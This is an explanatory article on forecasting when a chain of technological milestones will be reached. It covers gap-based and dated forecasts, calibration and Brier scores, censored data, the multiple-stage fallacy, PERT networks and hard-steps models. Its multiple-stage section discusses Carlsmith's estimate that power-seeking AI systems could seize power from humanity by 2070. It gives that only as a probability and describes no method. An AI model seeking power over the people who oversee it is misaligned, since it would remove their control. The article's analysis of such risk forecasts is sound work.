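# Forecasting a sequence of technological milestones: typical gaps versus predicted dates

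## Two ways to forecast when an advance will happen

Technology forecasting, as defined in the US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), includes attempts to predict what people will invent, when they will invent it, how well it will perform and how quickly it will spread. Timing is the part that matters here, and it can be forecast only for a milestone, which is an advance defined precisely enough that people can agree whether and when it happened.

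Forecasters use two methods to predict when a milestone will be reached. A dated forecast gives a calendar date for the milestone, or probabilities by calendar date. In a gap-based forecast, the forecaster starts from something that has already happened, estimates how long each later step usually takes, and adds up those times. A gap is the time between one milestone and the next that depends on it, and a chain is a series of milestones that people can reach only in order.

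### One chain, forecast both ways

Suppose a laboratory publishes a study in January 2027 in which a new vaccine protects animals. That is the first milestone. The second is a large trial in which the vaccine protects people, and the third is a licence from a regulator. The numbers that follow are invented and round enough to check by hand.

A gap forecaster bases her estimates on earlier vaccines. She puts the gap from animal study to successful trial at three years (30% likely), five years (40%) or nine years (30%), and the gap from trial to licence at one year (30%), two years (40%) or four years (30%). These gaps combine in nine ways, each giving a licence date in January of the year shown. If the two gaps are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of each combination.

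| | Licence 1 year later (30%) | Licence 2 years later (40%) | Licence 4 years later (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial succeeds in 2030 (30%) | 2031: 9% | 2032: 12% | 2034: 9% |
| Trial succeeds in 2032 (40%) | 2033: 12% | 2034: 16% | 2036: 12% |
| Trial succeeds in 2036 (30%) | 2037: 9% | 2038: 12% | 2040: 9% |

Sorting these by date and adding up the probabilities produces a dated forecast, with a 21% chance of a licence by January 2032, 58% by January 2034 and 91% by January 2038. The median, the date at which the running total passes one half, is January 2034. The mean, the probability-weighted average of the dates, is about eleven months later because a few long waits make it later. The 80% range runs from the forecaster's 10th percentile to the 90th, here January 2032 to January 2038, and should contain the outcome 80% of the time.

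Dates can also be converted to gaps, but they don't show how uncertain the forecaster is about the gap. Suppose a second forecaster names dates directly. She gives the trial a median of 2032 and an 80% range of 2030 to 2036, and the licence a median of 2034 and a range of 2032 to 2038. Subtracting the medians implies a gap of two years. Her figures match the table, where the gap varies from one year to four, but they would be the same if she thought that regulators always take two years and that only the trial date was uncertain. To recover her forecast of the gap, one has to ask her how the licence date would depend on the trial date.

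The two forms can disagree by a wide margin. Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from its users, has both. In October 2025, its median forecast for the first general AI system was June 2033, from about 1,800 forecasters. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks Metaculus users for the gap between "weak" artificial general intelligence, a less demanding version of the idea, and the first superintelligent AI. In the same month, the median answer from 332 people was 32.8 months, with a range from 9.46 to 135. At a different date, the post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* subtracted one dated Metaculus forecast from another and got a gap of about 57 months, while the median for the gap question was 25.82. The post says the questions may have defined weak AGI differently, and gives the small number of forecasters as another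 possible cause. Either could explain the mismatch even if the form of the question had no effect.

### What separates the two forms

Since each form converts into the other, at least roughly, the differences that count lie elsewhere. One is where the numbers come from. A gap forecaster usually leans on a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate what is typical, and the forecast is as good as the resemblance between those cases and the new one. Someone who names a date usually works from a judgement of the whole field, or extends a trend line until it reaches the required level. (This is a habit and no more. An expert can guess a gap with no history in mind.)

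The two methods also differ in how an error in one date affects the others. If the gap forecaster is wrong by three years about the trial, every later date in her chain shifts by three years too. She may also have misjudged the general pace of the field, a shared error that makes all her gaps too long or all of them too short. The multiplication in the table assumed no shared error, and the range widens if there is one. When a forecaster dates each milestone separately, an error in one date doesn't automatically shift the others, but the dates usually rest on the same view of the field and so tend to be wrong together. Separate dates can also contradict each other. A forecaster asked on different days might give the licence a 20% chance by 2031 and the trial only 15%, which is impossible if the licence requires the trial.

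The two methods also differ when a milestone slips. Suppose the trial succeeds only in January 2036. The gap forecaster can add her estimates of the second gap to that date, which gives a licence in 2037, 2038 or 2040, with a median four years later than before. The other forecaster's median of 2034 has passed, and what she published doesn't imply a particular replacement. The gap forecaster's revision could still be wrong, since a slow trial may be a sign that the second gap will be long as well.

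### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events occur. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast ranges are, and it can be measured before any outcome is known. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and they ran a simulation that shows why both are needed. In each of 10,000 rounds, an ideal forecaster saw the current state of a simulated system before forecasting, while a rival ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time. The ideal forecaster's 90% ranges contained 90.0% of the outcomes and the rival's contained 90.7%, so the two were about equally well calibrated. But the ideal forecaster's ranges averaged 3.29 units wide, compared with 4.65 for the rival's.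 A forecaster who quotes the historical spread of gaps for every new vaccine, promising or not, is much like the rival.

A set of 80% ranges can be checked by counting how many contain the date the milestone arrived, using every forecast whose 90th-percentile date has passed. A milestone that still hasn't arrived counts as a miss. Counting sooner would include the milestones that arrived quickly and leave out the slow ones. If 11 of 20 ranges contain the outcome, the rate is 55%, and the forecaster is overconfident, meaning the ranges are too narrow. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) also describes the opposite fault, underconfidence, in which ranges contain the outcome more often than they should. It also helps to record whether each miss was early or late. With 20 forecasts, about two milestones should arrive before their ranges and two after,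 so eight late arrivals would suggest that the predicted dates are systematically too early.

One missed date is only weak evidence that a forecaster is overconfident. Even with perfect calibration, half of all milestones arrive after the median date and a fifth fall outside the 80% range. If an overconfident forecaster's 80% ranges contain only half the outcomes, a miss has a probability of 50% for that forecaster and 20% for a calibrated one, so observing a miss multiplies the odds of overconfidence by 2.5. Ten forecasts may still not be enough to tell the two apart. If ten ranges are independent and each has an 80% chance of containing the outcome, six or fewer will do so about one time in eight.

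For a single number that reflects both calibration and sharpness, forecasters often use the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. For the 58% chance of a licence by January 2034, the two possible scores are:

- licence granted by then: (0.58 − 1)² = 0.18
- no licence by then: (0.58 − 0)² = 0.34

A forecaster who really believes 58% and states it can expect an average of 0.24. If she believes 58% but announces certainty, she can expect 0.42. Statisticians call a score proper when, as here, nobody can expect to gain by reporting something other than their real belief. This was the purpose from the start. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted to stop forecasters from playing the scoring system. He illustrated the score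 with ten forecasts of rain, which came to 0.19. Saying 30% every time, the actual frequency of rain in that sample, would have given 0.42. (He added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are twice what the modern yes-or-no version gives.)

### What a fair test would need

Old forecasts provide little evidence about which form is better calibrated. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy reviewed past exercises that looked ten or more years ahead and concluded that they taught little. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. One, from 1964, was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no accuracy figure attached. Few came with probabilities, and hardly any had a simple baseline for comparison, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy. Almost no study was designed to show why one forecaster did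 better than another. Open Philanthropy thinks the ideal would be a series of experiments set up in advance, but the results would take ten years or more.

An experiment comparing dated with gap-based forecasts would give the same milestones to the same forecasters and record both kinds of forecast before any outcome is known. However, a person who has just named two dates will probably subtract them when asked for the gap. One solution is to randomly assign each forecaster to give dates for some sequences and gaps for others, so that every sequence gets both kinds of forecast. The organisers would also have to write down beforehand how they will turn gaps into dates, including whether they treat the gaps as independent. Otherwise they could choose a conversion that favours one kind of forecast. Including a baseline, such as the unadjusted historical gap, would show whether either kind improves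 on it.

To compare the two kinds of forecast fairly, both have to be made at the same time. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated 10,000 products, each of which fails after three successive random waits averaging three months, two months and one month. Forecasters who knew none, one or two of those waits, and used what they knew perfectly, scored 1.37, 0.95 and 0.50 on the Brier score added up over every possible date, where lower is better. So a gap-based forecast updated after the first milestone would easily beat a dated forecast made before it, but because of the extra information rather than the form of the forecast.

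Milestones that nobody has reached yet are the hardest part of the scoring, and leaving them out can rank forecasters wrongly. In the same simulation, Taggart and colleagues set the cutoff at four months and scored only the 21% of products that had already failed. The best forecaster got 0.315, while a rival who had the same information but habitually expected failure too soon got a better (lower) score of 0.237. Applied to technology, that method would favour whoever names the earliest dates. The remedy is to score every case on each date up to the cutoff, comparing the probability the forecaster gave that the milestone would have happened by then with whether it had. With a cutoff at six months, adding up the Brier scores over those dates ranked the two correctly, with 0.232 for the best forecaster and 0.275 for the rival.

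The choice of cutoff can still change the result. One simulated forecaster knew two of the waits but habitually expected failure too late, and another knew only one wait but had no bias. The first scored better at six months (0.380 against 0.440) and slightly worse at twelve (0.943 against 0.920). A test of technology forecasts should therefore fix its scoring dates in advance, preferably several of them. It should also collect medians and percentiles, because Taggart and colleagues prove that with a fixed cutoff no scoring method can reliably reward an honest forecast of the mean, while medians and ranges between percentiles can still be scored.

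Sometimes observation stops at different times for different milestones. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, extend the approach to that case by cutting off the forecast in the same way as the data and then scoring it. Their method assumes that, given the known features of a case, the stopping time carries no information about when the event would have happened. Organisers who drop a milestone because it has begun to look hopeless would break that assumption. Scoring also can't distinguish between forecasts that differ only after the cutoff. With a fixed cutoff in 2032, two forecasts that agree up to that year receive the same score, even if one puts the licence in 2034 and the other in 2060.

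A convincing test of a forecasting method would need many chains of milestones, in fields that don't speed up and slow down together. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of calibration in most applied settings because forecast errors are often correlated, and a chain is an extreme case. If the animal study comes three years late, everything after it probably will too, so ten milestones in one chain are closer to one trial of the method than to ten.

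## Choosing milestones that follow one another

A gap-based forecast can go wrong if its list of milestones is vague, out of order or incomplete. Before estimating the gaps, a forecaster therefore writes a test for whether each milestone has been reached, checks that later milestones can't come before earlier ones, marks the steps that can run in parallel, and records the chance that developers will skip a step or never complete it.

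### Writing a test for each milestone

The US Navy had trouble with vague milestones in the 1950s while developing the Polaris submarine-launched missile. Managers followed the work on charts that gave each milestone a scheduled date. According to the Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958), many of the milestones used words such as "evaluate" or "test", so people could easily disagree about when the work was finished. Others, such as "successful test", could mean different things to the Navy and its contractors. The report recommended milestones that everyone understands the same way and can place at a specific point in time.

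When a milestone is vague, the measured gaps before and after it can vary by years. In an invented example, a laboratory demonstrates a desalination membrane in January 2010, a pilot plant runs for a week in January 2013, a full-sized plant completes its first year of supplying a town in January 2018, and the hundredth plant opens in January 2022. A forecaster wants to measure the gap between the laboratory demonstration and a membrane that "works in practice", and the gap from there to the hundredth plant. These gaps are three and nine years if the pilot plant counts as working in practice, but eight and four years if only the full year of supplying a town counts.

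Both pairs add up to the true total of 12 years, but a forecaster who mixes them will get the wrong total. This is easy to do if her figures come from different sources. If she takes 8 years from a historian who dated the milestone to the town and 9 from an engineer who dated it to the pilot plant, she gets 17 years. The opposite mixture gives 7.

A usable test might be: "A plant using the membrane has supplied at least 10,000 people with drinking water for twelve months in a row, according to the water authority's records." This specifies the scale, the duration and the evidence. The forecaster should also decide whether the milestone's date is the last day of the twelve months or the day the authority publishes its records.

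Tests can also be too narrow. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will seize power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith admits that his milestones aren't precise enough for a prediction market, but warns that overly precise versions can leave out relevant scenarios. A membrane that had supplied cruise ships for ten years would fail the town test, even though it plainly works. Forecasters can avoid this by asking what the next step depends on. If investors will pay for a hundred plants once they have seen a year of reliable operation, the test should be a year of reliable operation, whether or not the plant serves a town.

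### Order, parallel steps and steps that never happen

To check the order of two milestones, the forecaster tries to describe a way for the later one to happen without the earlier one. Sometimes this is impossible, as with opening a hundredth plant before a tenth. In other cases the order usually holds but has exceptions. A vaccine normally goes through a large trial in people before a regulator licenses it, but a regulator may accept animal evidence when a trial would be unethical or impractical. If such an exception is plausible, the forecaster can give it a probability, say 10%, and estimate the licence date separately for that route.

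The times for steps that can run in parallel shouldn't be added together. For example, a vaccine trial might need both a factory to make the doses and a network of clinics to give them. If the factory takes two years and the clinics take one, and work on both starts today, the trial can begin in two years. When the times are uncertain, the expected wait is usually longer than the average for either task, because either could finish last. When there are rival routes to a milestone, it is reached as soon as one of them succeeds, as when two laboratories are testing different vaccines and either would do.

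The chance that a step never happens can change a forecast more than any of the gaps. The earlier vaccine example assumed that the trial would eventually succeed, and put the chance of a licence by January 2034 at 58%. If there is instead a 40% chance that the trial never succeeds, and nothing else changes, the chance of a licence by January 2034 falls to 35% and the median moves from January 2034 to January 2038. The 80% range no longer has an upper end, because that would be the date when the probability of a licence reaches 90%, and the probability never rises above 60%.

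### Too few steps, or too many

Leaving out a step makes the estimated total time too short. If the forecaster forgets that someone must build a factory, and this delays the trial by two years, every later date in her chain will be two years early. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, argues that listing the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. The risk of missing a step is greatest when a forecaster adds up only the parts of the work she can think of. Past gaps between animal studies and successful trials already include the time people spent building factories, even if the forecaster didn't think of it.

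Listing many steps can cause the opposite error. When a forecaster multiplies together the chances of each step, a long list of moderate probabilities gives a tiny result. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. It matters when a forecaster estimates the chance that a chain will ever be completed, or completed by a deadline, but not when they only add up gaps.

In the standard example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages in August 2015 that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. The wiki page *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver's figures would then have given him at most a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 75%. The page allows that a low estimate in August may have been reasonable.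 Silver's likelier mistake was to assume that a candidate who had survived four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the remaining two.

Yudkowsky's main objection, which Kaufman quotes in full, is that each probability must be conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded. He says that even people who know this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one.

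Suppose a new battery has to get through five steps to reach the market, and a forecaster gives each step, considered alone, a 60% chance of success. Multiplying gives 0.6⁵, or an 8% chance of passing all five. But suppose her doubts are mostly about whether the battery's chemistry is sound. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it is. If it is sound, each step has a 90% chance of success, and if it isn't, each has a 15% chance. Each step considered alone still has a 60% chance, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60. But once the battery has passed the first step, the chance that its chemistry is sound rises to 0.54 / 0.60, or 90%, and the chance of passing the next step rises to 83%.

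| Step | Chance of getting this far, at 60% every time | Chance of this step after earlier successes | Chance of getting this far, using those chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 83% | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 89% | 44% |
| 4 | 13% | 90% | 39% |
| 5 | 8% | 90% | 35% |

The answer is 35%, more than four times the 8% that would be correct if the five doubts were independent.

Yudkowsky also argues that people overlook alternative routes, so some of the listed steps may not be necessary. Because people tend to choose probabilities near the middle, a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. He advises against using the method at all.

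Yudkowsky had singled out Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he knew of only one route to revival with a serious chance of working. He agreed that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and that his first version had so many categories of "other" failure that they added up to 75%. But he thinks the method is generally useful. Businesses use it to estimate what share of people will get through each stage on the way to a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall share. He gives no figures, and a business can check its estimates against thousands of customers, which nobody forecasting a new technology can do.

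In his report, Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) and got about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He called this a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false, and said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objected that anyone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them.

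Soares's own numbers are a small test of his objection. When he split the argument into three steps, he gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. With six steps, his quick estimates came to 69%. The extra steps lowered his answer, as he had predicted, but only by eight percentage points. Carlsmith got about 5% from both a six-step and a three-step version, but that isn't an independent check, because he had tried to make his probabilities consistent.

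Carlsmith replied that some outcomes need many things to go right, and combining them into one or two steps hides this. If the steps share a cause, he would make the cause a step of its own. In Silver's case, that means asking whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, while allowing that he might win without being one. The battery forecaster could likewise start by asking whether the chemistry is sound.

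Soares's remedy was to list the requirements for the opposite outcome too. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity's survival needs enough time to prepare (50%), an easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three. Overlooking alternative routes can therefore make either outcome look too unlikely, depending on which one the forecaster breaks into steps.

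Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the exact chance that the whole chain succeeds, if every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. People disagree about whether forecasters can supply such probabilities, and the evidence is a handful of cases that the two sides picked to support their views. A simple precaution is to estimate the whole chain as a single step as well, and to look for a reason if the answers differ widely. The same check works for time. A forecaster who divides a five-year gap into ten steps might allow a year for each because a year sounds reasonable, which doubles the total to ten years.

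### Mapping dependencies in a network

When several steps can run in parallel, a list no longer shows which of them matter for the final date. The Navy addressed this with PERT, originally short for Program Evaluation Research Task, which represents a project as a network of circles for events and arrows for the work that leads from one event to another. Engineers estimated an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic time for each arrow. The PERT team averaged these, giving the most likely time four times the weight of either extreme.

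In the worked example in the Navy's report, event 51 depends on events 52 and 53. Event 52 is expected in week 47 and is followed by 11 weeks of work, so that branch should be ready in week 58. Event 53 is expected in week 70 and is followed by 15 weeks of work, so its branch should be ready in week 85. Event 51 therefore can't be expected before week 85, and the branch through event 52 has 27 weeks to spare, which planners call slack. The final event should come seven weeks after event 51, in week 92. Planners call the path with no slack the critical path, because any delay along it delays the end of the project by the same amount.

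A forecaster can use such a network to judge which news matters. A 20-week delay on the branch through event 52 would not change the expected date of the final event, but it would use up most of the margin for further delays. A 20-week delay to event 53 would move that date from week 92 to week 112.

The Navy estimated that a network for the whole missile programme might need more than 5,000 events. It explained in its report that research is harder to schedule than other work because planners must schedule intellectual as well as physical work, a pioneering project has few earlier ones to compare it with, and unpredictable results force frequent changes to the plan. Someone planning the salt-removing membrane in 2010 might have listed "find a cheaper material" as the next step and later learned that the real obstacle was bacteria growing on the surface.

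Later methods accounted for some of this uncertainty. *A Generalized Network Approach to the Planning and Scheduling of a Research Project* added "decision boxes", where the work can take one of several routes, each with its own probability. Taylor and Moore, in *Project Management Using GERT Analysis*, describe a technique that also allows loops, so that a failed test can send a design back for more work, and lets a project end in more than one way. But planners using either method still have to think of the possible routes in advance.

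Polaris is poor evidence that drawing a network improves a forecast. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky argues that PERT did not contribute directly to the programme's technical success, and that the Special Projects Office cultivated the myth that the method worked.

The steps in research often become clear only afterwards, so a history of a successful technology can make its route look more predictable than it was. A forecaster can reduce this problem by defining milestones by result rather than by method. For example, "a vaccine protects people in a large trial" remains a usable milestone if researchers switch to another design, whereas "the protein vaccine passes its trial" may describe a trial that nobody ends up running.

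## Estimating typical gaps from past advances

The simplest estimate of the gap between two consecutive milestones is the average of similar past gaps. This average is a better guide when the gaps vary less. If ten past gaps all lasted between four and six years, five years is a sensible estimate for the next one. If nine lasted one year and the tenth lasted 41, the average is still five years, but no gap was close to that. Waiting times are called heavy-tailed when a few very long waits make up much of the total, as they do in the second case.

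### Waits counted in attempts

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured the waits between successive records in nine domains, using more than 6.8 million attempted solutions to about 6,700 tasks. Four are research fields: superconducting materials, protein structures, AI and computational biomedicine. Three are collections of programming and data-science contests. The other two are Formula 1 racing and a pair of laboratory experiments in which chains of participants tried to improve a wheel. One contest site, Kaggle, supplied 85% of the attempts, but they compared the domains separately and found similar patterns in all nine.

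For each task, an attempt counted as a record if it beat every earlier one. The waits between records were heavy-tailed, with lengths that roughly followed a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3. At an exponent of 2, doubling the length of a wait only halves the chance of waiting at least that long. If every attempt had the same chance of success, long waits would be much rarer. With a 10% chance each time, the average wait would be ten attempts, and 12% of waits would last longer than 20, 1.5% longer than 40 and 0.02% longer than 80.

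They recorded the remaining wait from every attempt, rather than once from each record, which gives extra weight to long waits. Suppose five waits last 1, 1, 1, 1 and 96 attempts. Their average is 20. Averaging the remaining wait from each of the 100 attempts gives about 47, because 96 of those attempts fall within the long wait. The larger figure is right for someone who starts watching at a random moment, but a forecaster who starts counting when a milestone is reached needs the smaller one.

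Records also became less frequent as attempts accumulated, but more slowly than they would by luck alone. If each attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution, the thousandth would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the best so far, and going from 1,000 attempts to 2,000 would raise the expected number of records by only 9%. If the chance of a record never fell, that number would double. All nine domains lay between these extremes. A typical gap estimated from a field's early history, counted in attempts, will therefore tend to be too short for later stages.

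The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the wait for the next one tended to be. A constant chance of success within each task could still produce this correlation if some tasks were easy and others hard, since a long drought would suggest that the task was hard. Either way, a long drought doesn't necessarily mean that the next record is close. The correlation also makes totals hard to predict. If records were independent events, a task expected to produce 100 of them would usually produce between about 90 and 110. In Yin and Wang's data, the spread grew roughly in proportion to the expected number rather than to its square root, so lucky and unlucky stretches did not average out.

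One model meant to explain these patterns represents a solution as a set of many components, each with its own score. A radical innovation replaces all the components with new random ones. An incremental innovation keeps the best solution so far and tries random replacements for one component until it finds a better one, then moves on to the next.

Suppose an engineer is working on a car's brakes and has tried ten designs at random. The chance that the next ten will all be worse than her best is one half, because the best of 20 random designs is equally likely to be in either group of ten. After 100 designs, she has the same chance of going another 100 without an improvement. Once she succeeds and turns to the gearbox, which nobody has refined yet, improvements come quickly again. Records therefore come in bursts separated by long stalls. Over many attempts, this pattern depends very little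 on the share of radical innovations, as long as some innovations are incremental. In the model, doubling the number of attempts from 1,000 to 2,000 increases the expected number of records by about 82%.

The model also implies that records should come faster when everyone can see the best solution and refine it. Yin and Wang tested this on programming contests, some of which hid the solutions for the first two days. Contestants set about 2.3 times as many records when solutions were visible as they did in the same length of time when solutions were hidden.

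These waits are measured in attempts, but a forecaster needs them in years. A wait of 1,000 attempts takes ten years if people make 100 attempts a year, but one year if they make 1,000. Hisano and Sornette (2012) faced this problem in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, when they studied how long mathematicians take to prove a conjecture. They could not reject the simplest model, a constant rate of 0.01 proofs per conjecture per year, which means an average wait of 100 years. But they concluded that they had too little data for a meaningful answer, and that growth in the number of mathematicians had hidden the true distribution.

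### Waits counted in years

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) measured gaps in calendar time. M'Hamdi and Jeong used about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues to follow 204 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each capability and year, they took the level that only the best 1% of new products exceeded. They counted an advance whenever the record for this level rose by more than about 26% from one year with enough data to the next. This gave 109 completed gaps.

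They measured how regular the gaps were with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. It is 0 when all gaps are equal and, in a long series, 1 when advances arrive at random at a constant rate. They got 0.793, which at first sight suggests that advances arrived a little more regularly than chance would produce.

That reading is probably wrong, because the series are so short. The 0.793 is an average over the 21 capabilities with at least two completed gaps, which had only about three gaps each. With exactly three gaps, purely random arrivals give an average of about 0.80 or 0.65, depending on which of two common standard deviation formulas one uses. The 0.793 is therefore not evidence of regularity.

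M'Hamdi and Jeong compared their figure with results from shuffled data rather than with 1. They shuffled the years of the advances within each capability 2,000 times and found that a result as unusual as theirs had a probability of 0.006. This was below their threshold of 0.0125, which they chose because they ran four tests. When they shuffled the years only within eight-year blocks, to allow for slow changes in the general pace, the probability rose to 0.032, above the threshold.

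Another of their tests resembles Yin and Wang's comparison of past and future waits. In it, each further year without an advance lowered the odds of one by about 9%. A pattern this strong had a probability of 0.048 under the full shuffle and 0.716 under the shuffle within blocks. So the apparent tendency for long waits to continue may come from fast and slow periods that affected many components at once. If so, a forecaster would learn more from the current pace of the whole field than from how long one capability has gone without an advance.

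M'Hamdi and Jeong also used the history of each capability to forecast whether it would advance in a given year. Their model used the time since the last advance, the current level and two measures of recent change. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they fitted the model to earlier years and tested it on that year. The calibration slope was 0.436. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the forecasts differed too much from one another. At 0.436, when the model gave one capability four times the odds of another, the real odds were only about 1.8 times as high.

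The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0980. Advances occurred in 262 of the 2,393 cases, or 10.9%, and forecasting 10.9% every time would have scored slightly better, at about 0.0975. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody could have known the overall frequency in advance, but it shows how little the model gained from each capability's own history. Adding 20 facts about products and manufacturers made the forecasts worse, with a slope of 0.057 and a Brier score of 0.1048. When this larger model gave chances between 20% and 30%, advances followed only 10.7% of the time.

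Both studies provide only indirect evidence about chains of milestones, because each follows a single measure as it improves. In a chain, the gaps can involve different kinds of work. The gap between a successful vaccine trial and a licence, for example, may be more regular than the gap before it, because a regulator follows a set procedure. Still, the studies show that a forecaster shouldn't assume gaps are regular without checking. If she has only a handful of past cases, she should give a wide range as well as an average.

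### Gaps that have not ended yet

Some gaps are unfinished when a forecaster collects her data. Leaving them out makes the typical gap look too short, since long gaps are the most likely to be unfinished. The problem can be large. M'Hamdi and Jeong left out gaps that had no observed beginning or end, and their counts imply that 138 of the 204 capabilities contributed no completed gap.

Suppose five completed gaps lasted 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 years, and a sixth has been running for 6 years. The completed gaps average 4 years. Treating the sixth as if it ended today raises the average to 26/6, or 4.3 years, which is still too short because that gap isn't over. If milestones arrive at random at a constant rate, the best estimate of the average gap is the total waiting time divided by the number of arrivals, 26/5, or 5.2 years.

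If the rate is λ, the probability density for a gap that ends after t years is λe^(−λt), and the probability that a gap is still running after t years is e^(−λt). Multiplying the densities for the five finished gaps by the probability for the unfinished one gives λ⁵e^(−26λ). This is largest when λ = 5/26, so the estimated average gap is 1/λ, or 5.2 years. The unfinished gap adds six years to the total waiting time in the exponent, but it doesn't add a factor of λ because its milestone hasn't arrived yet.

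Five arrivals are too few to estimate the average gap precisely. An approximate 80% range for the true average is 3.3 to 10.7 years. Even if the average were exactly 5.2 years and the rate were constant, half of all gaps would be shorter than 3.6 years and a tenth would be longer than 12.

If the rate isn't constant, the forecaster can use the Kaplan–Meier method, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. She works out what share of the gaps survived each date at which one ended, using only the gaps still running at that point:

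- Five of the six gaps lasted longer than two years, which is 5/6.
- Three of those five lasted longer than three years, so the chance of lasting that long is 5/6 × 3/5 = 1/2.
- Two of those three lasted longer than four years, so the chance falls to 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

Without the unfinished gap, she would have put the chance of a gap longer than four years at only one in five. But the method can't help much with the longest waits. Only one gap in the example has lasted more than six years, so the data provide almost no information about how often a gap lasts ten or twenty years. If waits are heavy-tailed, these long gaps affect the average most.

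Both methods also assume that an unfinished gap resembles the others and will eventually end. The forecaster has to separately estimate the chance that it never ends, as in the vaccine example.

### Chains that finished against the odds

Past cases can also mislead a forecaster if they include only completed chains. Suppose 10,000 inventors each have an idea that needs a working prototype and then a way to manufacture it. The chance of finishing each step is constant over time, and the first step would take 200 years on average and the second 2,000. After 30 years, about 11 of the inventors will have finished both steps by luck. A historian who studies only those 11 will find that each step took about ten years on average.

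The dates don't show that both steps are hard, or that the second is ten times as hard as the first. A forecaster who applies the ten-year figure to a new idea will be far too optimistic, because such an idea has only about a 5% chance of reaching a prototype within ten years. Even with a prototype, its chance of reaching manufacture within another ten years is about 0.5%.

The physicist Brandon Carter developed this argument to explain the timing of human evolution. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) calls a step "hard" if it would eventually happen given unlimited time but is unlikely in the time available. For example, rolling two sixes in a row is a hard step with only a dozen throws of a die, but not with hundreds. If n hard steps had to happen in order and all happened within a period T, each step took T/(n + 1) on average, however hard it was, and the average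 time left over at the end is the same.

The reason is easiest to see with two steps, with rates a and b. The probability density for passing the first at time x and the second at time y is ae^(−ax) × be^(−b(y−x)). When both steps are hard, a and b are so small that both exponentials stay close to 1 throughout the period, so the density is close to ab whatever the dates are. The rates determine how likely both steps are to happen within the period, but if both do, every pair of dates in the right order is about equally likely. The dates are therefore distributed approximately like two random points on a line of length T, which on average divide it into three equal pieces.

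*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) illustrates the result with a person who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. Each lock has one more dial than the last, so it takes ten times as long to open on average.

| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
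| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |

The average time left over is also 0.24 hours. The two easy locks take nearly their usual time, so past gaps still help estimate how long easy steps take. The hour-long limit almost completely determines the times for the hard locks. Individual times vary widely, with a standard deviation of at least 76% of the average, so a real series of hard steps would look uneven.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues applied the idea to life on Earth in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021). In one version, the origin of life took 0.4 billion years, cells with nuclei another 2.0 billion, sexual reproduction 0.6 billion and intelligence 1.2 billion. About a billion years remain before the brightening Sun makes the planet unsuitable for complex life. Carter's formula gives an average gap of 5.2/5, or 1.04 billion years, and the observed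 gaps vary around it about as much as expected.

They then compared these gaps with many possible values for the true average times, adjusting for the fact that nobody would be here to study the dates unless all the transitions had finished in time. The dates were strong evidence against averages much shorter than the observed gaps, but did not rule out averages many orders of magnitude longer. In versions with three or four transitions, there was about a 99% probability that the rates would give a planet like Earth less than a 1% chance of producing intelligent life. Without the adjustment, the same dates would imply that all the transitions almost certainly happen within 100 billion years.

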